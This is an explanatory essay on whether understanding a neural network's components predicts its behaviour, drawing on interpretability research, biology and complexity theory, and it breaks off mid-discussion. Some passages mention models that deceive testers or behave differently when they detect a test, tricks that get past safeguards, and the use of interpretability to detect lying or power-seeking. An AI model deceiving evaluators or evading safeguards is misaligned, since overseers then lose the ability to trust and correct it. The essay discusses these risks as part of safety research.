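# Does Understanding a Neural Network's Components Predict Its Overall Behaviour? Evidence from Theory, Biology and AI

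## What components, circuits and predictions are

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that examines the internal parts of trained neural networks to learn how they compute their outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the numbers that determine what a network does, so no design document explains its behaviour. Many researchers in the field hope that understanding the parts will let them predict what a network will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Critics dispute that understanding the parts will make such predictions possible, and some argue that a complex system's behaviour does not follow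 from its parts in any usable way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as largely untested the related assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer.

### From text to output

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on, each vector has 768 entries.

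The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-2 Small has 12). Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vectors it receives. If h stands for the vectors entering a layer, the layer first computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), which goes on to the next layer. Because layers only add to the vectors, each final vector is the starting vector plus every update, apart from some rescaling. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Transformers are suited to being studied part by part mainly because researchers can ask how much each part added to the total.

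The attention step moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads that work in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 Small). At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the more weight the position gets. The head then blends "value" vectors from all those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the blend to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, passes each entry of the expanded vector, called a neuron, through a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. To write a reply, the program picks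 a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights are the numbers that define all these steps, and GPT-2 Small has about 124 million of them. After training, they stay the same for every input, while the network's activity, the vectors flowing through it, changes with each input. Anyone who has the model file can read every weight and record all of the activity exactly, but interpreting these numbers is difficult.

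### Features, ablation and steering

A component is any part of a network that researchers can study separately, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a layer. Neurons are awkward to study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores concepts as directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space with n dimensions has only n directions exactly at right angles, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them.

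For this reason, researchers often work with features, which are patterns of activity that represent something, such as a concept or a property of the input. These patterns are commonly directions in the space of activity vectors. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's activity should predict whether the concept is present, and changing it should change the behaviour connected with the concept.

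The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes an activity vector from the network being studied and rebuilds it as a combination of a few directions from a long list of candidates. Its training balances accurate reconstruction against using few directions at once. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which each direction is active and guesses a label for it, such as "geographic names". According to Barez and colleagues, many of the extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role.

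To test whether a component plays a causal role, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero, since later layers may rely on its usual level. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across those inputs but keeps what they share. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on a different input. Steering adds a chosen direction to the network's activity while it runs. In chat models, researchers have found a direction that makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request. This is useful for control, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on that direction alone.

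### One circuit in GPT-2 Small

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular task. The most studied example in a language model is completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences. Across 100,000 of them, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the gap between the two names' logits, which averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

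They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what the head sent along one path with what it sent when the sentence contained three unrelated names. If the gap shrank, the head mattered by that path. They then looked for the heads that fed the important heads, and so on back towards the input. The circuit they arrived at has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes, and its main line has three steps:

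1. Some heads detect that a name (John) has occurred twice.
2. Others use this to steer the last group of heads away from the repeated name.
3. The last group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name (Mary) to the output.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, 87% of the gap remained. They also tested individual roles. Given a name to attend to, the name movers put it among the model's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The study therefore found a real mechanism and showed that a person can describe it in ordinary words, which was far from obvious in 2022.

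It left a good deal unexplained, however. When the team knocked out all the name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. This surprised the team, and anyone forecasting from the three-step story would have expected a collapse. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and ran a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that both get worse by a similar amount. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random but failed when a search procedure chose them to make it fail. In the worst case, the circuit and the full model differed by 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. The team left the MLPs switched on throughout. The model fails at the task without the later MLPs, and the study doesn't explain what they contribute.

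The 87% figure also depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small, reasonable changes. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. Cutting the connections between heads instead pushed the typical score well above 100%, while ablating at every position in the sentence lowered it. Scores for single sentences varied enormously, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual inputs. Miller and colleagues also point out that mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains *which* name the model produces, but not why it produces a name at all.

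### Four things one might predict

"Predicting a network's behaviour" can mean at least four different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The most modest kind of prediction is about the effect of changing a component. The researcher chooses the component, the change and the test inputs, and can check the prediction within seconds. The effect is hard to predict because the rest of the network responds to the change, as the backup heads did.

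Predicting the answer to a new input is harder, because the forecaster no longer chooses which components matter. They must first know whether the input will engage the mechanism they have studied. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found that a circuit traced on one version of a task often fails on another. Also, most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token, but an answer may contain hundreds, each depending on the ones before it.

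Researchers can also try to predict the rate of a behaviour over many inputs, such as how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice in a million conversations. For common behaviours this may be easier than predicting single answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a circuit can be wrong on many individual sentences and still look accurate on average. Few errors cancel when the behaviour is rare. The estimate then depends on a tiny fraction of unusual inputs, and a small mistake about how components interact on those inputs can make it badly wrong. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this case, where the probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

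Other predictions concern how a model will behave after retraining, or in a setting where nobody has tried it. Retraining changes the weights, so a description of the old network's mechanisms may no longer apply, and the forecaster needs some theory of how training alters them. In an untried setting, the weights are the same but the inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from those on which the model was trained or studied, and they may activate parts that no one has examined. Sharkey and colleagues list both as open problems. They add that proving mathematically how a large, general system will behave requires far more understanding than the field had in 2025.

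### Running the model as the standard of comparison

Anyone who has a model can run it, so a claim that knowledge of its parts predicts its behaviour must show that this knowledge reveals something that running the model would not reveal as easily. Researchers call a prediction made from outputs alone a behavioural baseline. Sharkey and colleagues report the criticism that interpretability studies have often omitted such baselines. They also wrote in early 2025 that interpretability-based methods did not yet outperform methods that ignore a model's internals, though they thought methods that came close were still worth developing.

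For predicting a model's answer to a single new input, running the model is a nearly unbeatable baseline, and it takes only one run. Likewise, one can find the effect of ablating a component by ablating it. Knowledge of the components can still help by suggesting inputs that nobody would have thought to try. Wang and colleagues tried this with their circuit, which depends on detecting the repeated name. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that Mary's name occurred twice, as John's did. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John did not hurt performance. However, they concede that with enough effort one could have found these examples without the circuit.

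For rates, the baseline is random sampling. Averaging over n runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by n, and seeing an event of probability p once takes about 1/p runs. A mechanistic estimate is an estimate of a network's average behaviour deduced from its weights. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, sets the goal of making such estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. ARC gives the example of an alarm that goes off only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, one can measure each separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Waiting for the alarm itself would take around 10¹⁸ runs.

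All of the saving comes from the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. ARC has in mind explanations perhaps as large as the network itself, which a program would use. It doesn't expect a person to check claims like this by reading the network.

Running the present model reveals little about how it will behave after retraining or in untried settings. The baseline for these predictions is to retrain a copy and test it, or to extrapolate from how similar models turned out, which can be expensive or unreliable. Testing is also weak when a model behaves differently because it has detected signs of a test, which Barez and colleagues count among the main limits of judging models by their outputs. Knowledge of the parts could help most in these cases and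 for very rare behaviours, but the Mary-and-John circuit demonstrated nothing close to prediction of this kind.

### Genome, gene expression and phenotype

Biologists have faced the same question for longer, and they have terms that roughly correspond to each level of a network. An organism's genome is its complete set of DNA, including its genes, the stretches that cells use as templates for proteins and other working molecules. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome, but liver cells and nerve cells do very different things because they use different genes. Gene expression is how actively a cell uses each gene, and biologists usually measure it by the amounts of RNA, the copies that a cell makes of its genes. The phenotype is the resulting set of observable traits, such as height, blood pressure and diseases. A network's weights are like the genome because they stay fixed from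 one input to the next, its activity is like gene expression, and its behaviour is like the phenotype. Ablation corresponds to a gene knockout, in which biologists disable a gene to see what happens. The comparison has limits. For example, AI researchers can read every weight, record all the activity and run the same network on the same input as often as they like, but biologists can't do the equivalent with a patient.

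## The argument from complex systems and the replies to it

Critics of mechanistic interpretability take much of their case from biology. They argue that a large network, like a cell or a brain, is a complex system, and that nobody can foretell what such a system will do by cataloguing its parts. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make this argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Without its examples, it has three premises and a conclusion:

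1. A large network's behaviour comes from a vast number of weak, nonlinear interactions between its components.
2. A description short enough for a person to grasp leaves out most of these interactions, and with them the rare cases that no simple rule covers.
3. Rare cases are often where the dangers lie, so they matter most for safety.
4. Therefore, mapping a network's components will not give people the predictions they want.

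In a nonlinear system, a component's effect depends on the state of the others, so researchers can't just measure the components one at a time and add up the effects, as they could in a linear system, where each component adds a fixed amount to the result. Ablating each of GPT-2 Small's attention heads on its own takes 144 experiments, but ablating every pair takes 10,296, and ablating every possible combination takes about 2 × 10⁴³. The combinations matter because removing some heads can change the effect of others, as in the Mary-and-John circuit, where the backup heads did much more when the name movers were missing.

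The weakness of the interactions matters too, because if a few strong ones settled each output, a short description could simply list them.

Someone who accepts all three premises can still expect a map of the components to predict a network's usual behaviour well. They can also expect a computer program to use a description that is far too long for a person to use.

### Anderson's physics and Lazebnik's radio

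The doubt that a system's behaviour can be worked out from its parts is much older than modern AI. The physicist Anderson gave the classic statement of this doubt in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including living bodies, but denied that scientists who know those laws can therefore work out everything else from them.

One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base to the other side, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a heavier molecule of the same shape, flips at a tenth of that rate. Physicists have never seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate, and it no longer makes sense to expect a sugar molecule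 of about 40 atoms to flip. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but a chemist studying sugar needs a different concept, that of fixed left-handed and right-handed forms. Anderson thought that every level of science needs new concepts like this and that finding them is hard. For example, physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed.

Anderson called working up from the parts "synthesis" and expected it to be "all but impossible". But he thought that analysis, or taking a system apart to explain what it does, could be very fruitful. For example, he doubted that Brian Josephson would have discovered a new electrical effect without an understanding of superconductivity. Anderson's argument therefore only partly supports the critics, because interpretability researchers usually start from behaviour they have already seen and trace it back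 to components, which is analysis. They need synthesis only when they use their knowledge of the components to predict behaviour that nobody has observed, which is the use in dispute.

Thirty years later, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik criticised how his field studied parts. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagines biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it should play music. They buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one by one. One biologist finds that the music stops without the wire that connects the aerial, and names the aerial the Most Important Component. A rival finds that some radios play well without the aerial but need a graphite object instead. The dispute lasts until a third researcher finds the switch that determines which of the two the radio uses.

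In the end, the biologists know every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. This is enough to fix a radio with a burnt-out part, but not one with several adjustable parts out of tune, because tuning changes neither how the parts look nor how they connect.

Lazebnik still supported studying parts, but wanted biologists to describe them in a more exact language, as engineers do. A trained repairman could fix the radio with a circuit diagram, which records the quantities that matter, such as the capacitance of each capacitor. Lazebnik rejected the excuse that cells are too complex for such a language. He argued that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one, and that systems look less complex as people understand them better.

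Other biologists have questioned the comparison. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, points out that a radio comes with an instruction manual, whereas evolution produced the circuits of a cell. A trained network is more like the cell in this respect, so there may be no tidy diagram to find. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues that biologists can edit genomes, as hackers alter software, without any deep understanding of the organism. Similarly, people can steer a chatbot towards a change they want without being able to predict everything else it will do.

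### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned Lazebnik's joke into an experiment. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and nearly identical to the one in the Atari games console. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. That team used the wiring diagram to build a simulator that could run real games and show the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete map of the chip, and could record all its activity and change any part of it. They also knew the right answer, since engineers understand the chip fully.

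They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, so the recordings cover only what the chip did as each game started up.

Jonas and Kording began with the equivalent of ablation, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. The other 1,565 transistors made no difference. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and have no special connection with any game, but a researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording thought the results were unlikely to hold for other games.

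They then tried a range of standard methods from neuroscience:

| Method | What it found | The problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A close relationship for a few transistors | The five examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
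| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak correlations for most pairs | Treating the transistors as independent failed badly for larger groups |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between regions | It missed a real influence in one game and suggested a false one in another |
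| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These are real signals, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

None of this revealed what electrical engineering students learn about processors. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and, if necessary, stores the result. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders, and the adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic.

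The study is good evidence that complete data are not enough, and the correlation result illustrates the critics' first premise by showing that interactions which look negligible in pairs can matter a great deal together. The study is much weaker evidence for their second premise, because the chip does have an explanation that people can grasp, and the methods missed it. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods, and thought it would have helped to control exactly what code the chip was running, to know in advance that processors contain adders, or to have techniques that look for structure at several levels. Interpretability researchers can already do the first of these, at least roughly. Wang and colleagues, for example, used sentences about Mary and John because such sentences isolate one task.

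The simulator reproduced the chip's behaviour from its wiring diagram, so knowledge of the parts was enough to predict the whole by simulating them. The attempt to extract a shorter description failed. Jonas and Kording judged whether their results amounted to a satisfying understanding, but they didn't measure how well each method could predict the chip's behaviour on a new game.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against mapping circuits

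Hendrycks and Hiscott describe complex systems as having "countless weak nonlinear connections" and point out that scientists rarely study such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own decisions. A driver may not know why one parking space seemed better than the one beside it, because too many small influences contributed to the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that an AI model's reasoning follows steps that a human can understand.

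Their best argument compares the size of a model with the size of a summary of it. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. On this view, much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, so a summary of its main features will be least accurate in those cases, where risks often arise.

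This argument seems right about a summary of the whole model but less convincing about a summary of one behaviour. A paragraph on how GPT-2 Small picks the name "Mary" can't replace the model, but it may still be true and useful. Even in this case the critics are partly right, because the circuit matched the model on average but did poorly on many individual sentences.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's track record, and describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different kinds in another dataset. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla,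 a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. These examples show that plausible explanations often fail outside the data that suggested them. They don't show that better methods would fail too, and "nonexistent" is fair only if scientific findings with no practical use don't count as returns.

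Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they propose starting with representations, patterns of activity across many neurons, instead of neurons and circuits. In this approach, called representation engineering, a researcher might record a model's activity on honest and dishonest statements, find a direction that separates the two, and then use it to monitor or steer the model. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, such methods have already made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and have removed knowledge with dangerous uses. They add that models often behave much the same after researchers delete whole layers, which suggests to them that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

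Their proposal faces the same problem, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit and so should also leave out the rare cases. It can do better only if the higher level has regularities that the lower level lacks, as with pressure and temperature in a gas. That is possible, but the complexity of the system doesn't guarantee it. The proposal also differs less from mechanistic interpretability than it seems to, because the features that sparse autoencoders find are directions across many neurons too.

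### The case for looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. He argues that people cannot predict or rule out harmful behaviour in AI models largely because they don't understand the models' internal mechanisms. Testing is especially unreliable if a model might deceive its testers, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Similarly, developers don't know that a trick can get past a model's safeguards until somebody finds it, but understanding the internals might let them block such tricks systematically.

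Amodei wants something like a brain scan that would have a high chance of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. This avoids part of the argument about length, because a safety team might recognise signs of deception without a complete account of the model, just as a doctor can recognise a tumour on a scan without explaining the whole brain. Hendrycks and Hiscott use the same comparison differently, noting that MRI scans show which regions are active but can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron.

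The essay makes a stronger case for the value of such a scan than for its feasibility. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He expected models to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced only a few by hand. One traced circuit links "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin". Amodei nevertheless bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

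In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue more directly that studying mechanisms makes extrapolation possible. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, and methods that explain one decision at a time don't help much, because they show which parts of an input mattered in that case but not what the model will do in the next. Kästner and Crook think that predicting behaviour in new situations requires knowledge of a system's functional organisation, meaning what its important components do and how they work together.

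Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests didn't reveal this problem. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and anyone who knows about these neurons can see why labels would cause such errors. This is a good example of a component suggesting a kind of failure. But sticking a label on an apple is a very easy test once someone thinks of it, and Kästner and Crook don't show that studying the neurons was the quickest way to think of it.

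They also describe a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detects curves. It involves about 50,000 parameters over five layers, but a few sentences are enough to explain it. Simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into detectors for full curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, following this explanation, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. This is synthesis in Anderson's sense, and it shows that some parts of a network have a short description. But curve detection is an early step in vision, and reproducing one component's responses is far from predicting how the whole classifier will label an unfamiliar image.

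Kästner and Crook answer the objection that models are too complex by arguing that researchers needn't examine every parameter. The same patterns recur many times within a network, and an abstract description is often enough. They add that insights may carry over from one model to another, which would reduce the work. They concede that knowing a model's mechanisms won't let researchers precisely predict all the effects of deploying it in a real social setting.

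Many researchers who study how networks learn also reject the idea that complexity rules out theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that fairly simple laws already describe some overall quantities, such as how a model's performance improves with its size. They see their work as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology, with a psychology of models above both. Simple laws of this kind are encouraging for people who want to predict averages, but they don't answer the critics' point about rare cases, because the theory that Simon and colleagues expect deliberately gives up detail.

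### Explanations for a program to use

The argument from length depends on the assumption that a person has to understand the explanation, but an algorithm could use it instead. The Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates are an attempt at this, with explanations that may be as large as the network itself. On a more modest scale, Anthropic already uses an AI system to label features, because there are far too many for people to label.

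This reply accepts most of what Hendrycks and Hiscott believe about complexity, including that no paragraph can capture a large model. But an explanation too large for people to read is useful only where it works better than running the model, as it might for very rare failures. People also need some other reason to trust the result. Simon and colleagues make a related point about leaving the theory of deep learning to AI. They argue that some human oversight will be necessary unless people trust AI systems to police themselves, and that a theory humans can follow would help with that oversight. People could trust a mathematical proof without understanding it, because a small program can check a very long proof. An estimate that rests on plausible assumptions gives them much less reason for trust.

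### How networks differ from organisms, and how they don't

Much of the dispute depends on how far lessons from biology apply to networks. Networks are easier to study in several ways:

- **Every weight is readable.** Lazebnik's biologists couldn't see how the radio's parts were tuned, but researchers can see the equivalent in a network. Developers also know the architecture, the training data and the training procedure.
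- **Copies are exact.** Researchers can change one copy and keep another for comparison, whereas even closely related animals differ.
- **Interventions are cheap and repeatable.** A researcher can switch off one attention head for a single word, restore it and try again a thousand times.
- **Measurements have no noise.** Researchers still have to choose what to measure, though, and different choices can support different explanations, as happened with the 87% score for the Mary-and-John circuit.

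In other ways networks are much like organisms. They are similar in scale, since a large model has billions of weights and perhaps as many concepts. They are also similar in their redundancy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the way attention heads make up for missing ones with results from animal experiments. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches impairs their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. In mice, activity that prepares a movement quickly returns after researchers silence one side of the relevant brain area, but not after they silence both. The effect of removing a part is therefore a poor guide to what the part normally does.

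Like organisms, networks also act in open-ended surroundings. A chatbot's answer depends on what users write and, if it can browse the web, on pages that didn't exist when researchers studied it, and nobody can read either from its weights.

The advantages on the first list help researchers find mistakes quickly. They may disprove a bad theory about a network within an hour, while a bad theory about a disease can last for decades. But Jonas and Kording had all four advantages with their chip, and the standard methods still did not reveal how it worked.

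Hu and colleagues also report that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and across model sizes, even when different components carry it out. Likewise, separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual features that together cover the same region of activity. This fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for studying higher levels. It also fits Kästner and Crook's hope that insights will carry over between models, as long as researchers describe the algorithm and don't just list its parts.

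### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that a network's weights and input together determine the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and that no person can follow every interaction. They disagree on matters of fact, some of which experiments could settle.

One open question is how concentrated the causes of a network's behaviour are. If a few strong pathways determine even its unusual answers, predictions should improve quickly as researchers add detail to their description of the network. If those answers depend instead on thousands of weak interactions, predictions for rare inputs should stay poor until the description is nearly as large as the network. Researchers could test this by adding detail step by step and scoring predictions for rare and common inputs separately.

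Another question is whether a mechanism found on one set of inputs works the same way on others. Kästner and Crook's case for extrapolation depends on it doing so, but the circuits that Rai, Geva and Yao traced often failed on a different version of the same task.

Amodei's case also requires that internal evidence reveal problems a determined tester would miss. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, studying representations should reveal these problems better than studying circuits. A fair comparison would use models with known hidden problems and give each method the same time and money.

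It is also unclear whether a program can use an enormous explanation to predict a model's behaviour with less computation than running the model. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their behaviour with less computation than running them. How far this applies to trained networks is partly a mathematical question.

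## What theory says about deriving behaviour from weights

A network's weights and its input fix the probabilities of its outputs, so anyone with the model file could in principle derive its behaviour. It is hard to do this with less computation than running the network takes. Most of the negative results in theory concern exact answers or worst cases. There are positive results on guarantees and averages, but so far they cover only tiny or untrained networks.

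### Irreducible systems and coarse questions

The idea of computational irreducibility comes from Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule gives each cell a new value based only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Under some of them, the row soon settles into a repeating pattern, so one can work out its state after a million steps without computing each step. Under others, no such shortcut seems to exist. According to Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002), predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many steps as running it, even for someone who knows the rule and the starting row exactly.

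*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) applies this to AI. It argues that an advanced AI agent and its surroundings will plausibly form an irreducible system, as ecosystems do. In that case, it argues, the most efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour in an environment will be to run it in that exact environment.

Irreducibility matters little for a single token, because a transformer produces one in a fixed number of steps and running it takes little compute. It matters more for an agent that works for days, since each action depends on earlier ones and on whatever the agent encounters. But nobody has proved that such agents are irreducible, and proofs are rare even for cellular automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can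 carry out any computation that a computer can.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether a forecaster can do better by predicting less detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the information in each block, and looked for a new rule that predicts what remained. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if one groups its cells in threes and records only whether all three are 1, a very simple rule predicts the record perfectly. A block stays "all 1" only if both of its neighbours were also "all 1", so solid stretches shrink from both ends.

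Some predictions are possible even for rule 110. The sequence 01010 can occur in its starting row but never afterwards. Any five neighbouring cells depend only on seven cells one step earlier, so checking all 128 possible sets of seven proves this. Safety researchers would like to prove similarly that a network never produces a certain output. But they can't just choose whichever statement is easiest to prove, and almost nothing else about rule 110's behaviour follows from the fact about 01010.

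A commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* made a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves without running it. The post itself accepts that coarse models can make robust predictions, though probably narrow ones. So irreducibility rules out shortcuts to the exact outcome of a long process, but leaves open whether we can estimate how often a model fails with little computation.

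### The cost of finding a circuit

Even where a useful explanation exists, researchers have to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much work this takes as networks grow. In one of the many versions of the task they defined for MLPs, the researcher looks for a small set of neurons that, with all the others removed, gives the same output as the whole network on one input. Checking a proposed set is easy, since it only requires running the reduced network. Finding one is harder, because a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets.

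Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that this version is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the task is even harder, because just checking a candidate circuit is difficult. For many versions, settling for an approximate answer doesn't help. They also found some easier versions. For example, a fast algorithm can find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't do without, although its other neurons may be superfluous.

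These results describe the worst case, which includes networks deliberately built to encode a hard problem. Training may rarely produce such networks, and engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-hard problems. The results also concern small circuits, which people want because they are easier to read. A program that only has to predict the network does not need the smallest circuit. The results do help explain why circuit searches rely on shortcuts that are not guaranteed to work, and why a circuit such as the one for Mary and John can pass random checks but fail when someone searches deliberately for errors.

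### Different explanations of the same network

A search for the circuit behind a behaviour can also turn up many that fit equally well. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained MLPs on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for a computer to list every candidate circuit and every way of reading it as a set of logic gates. For a single network, dozens of circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had many readings. They then started instead from possible algorithms and looked for patterns of activity that matched them. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

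In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, because several fit the evidence equally well. They give the same predictions for the inputs that researchers used to select them, but their predictions may differ for an unfamiliar input or when someone alters a component. Neuroscientists face a similar problem in animals, where differently tuned circuits can produce the same rhythm. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts well and lets people control the network. That seems reasonable, but the predictions worth testing are then those that differ between the explanations.

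A dispute about slightly larger networks shows how hard it can be to tell rival explanations apart. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects in a row form what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and reversed. Two teams trained small networks to take a pair of these rearrangements and name the single one that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 pairs, and the networks learned the task almost perfectly, so the dispute was about how they did it.

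Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks combined rearrangements by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. On this account, a network turns its inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. It scores each c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for a·b·c⁻¹, which is highest when c is the right answer.

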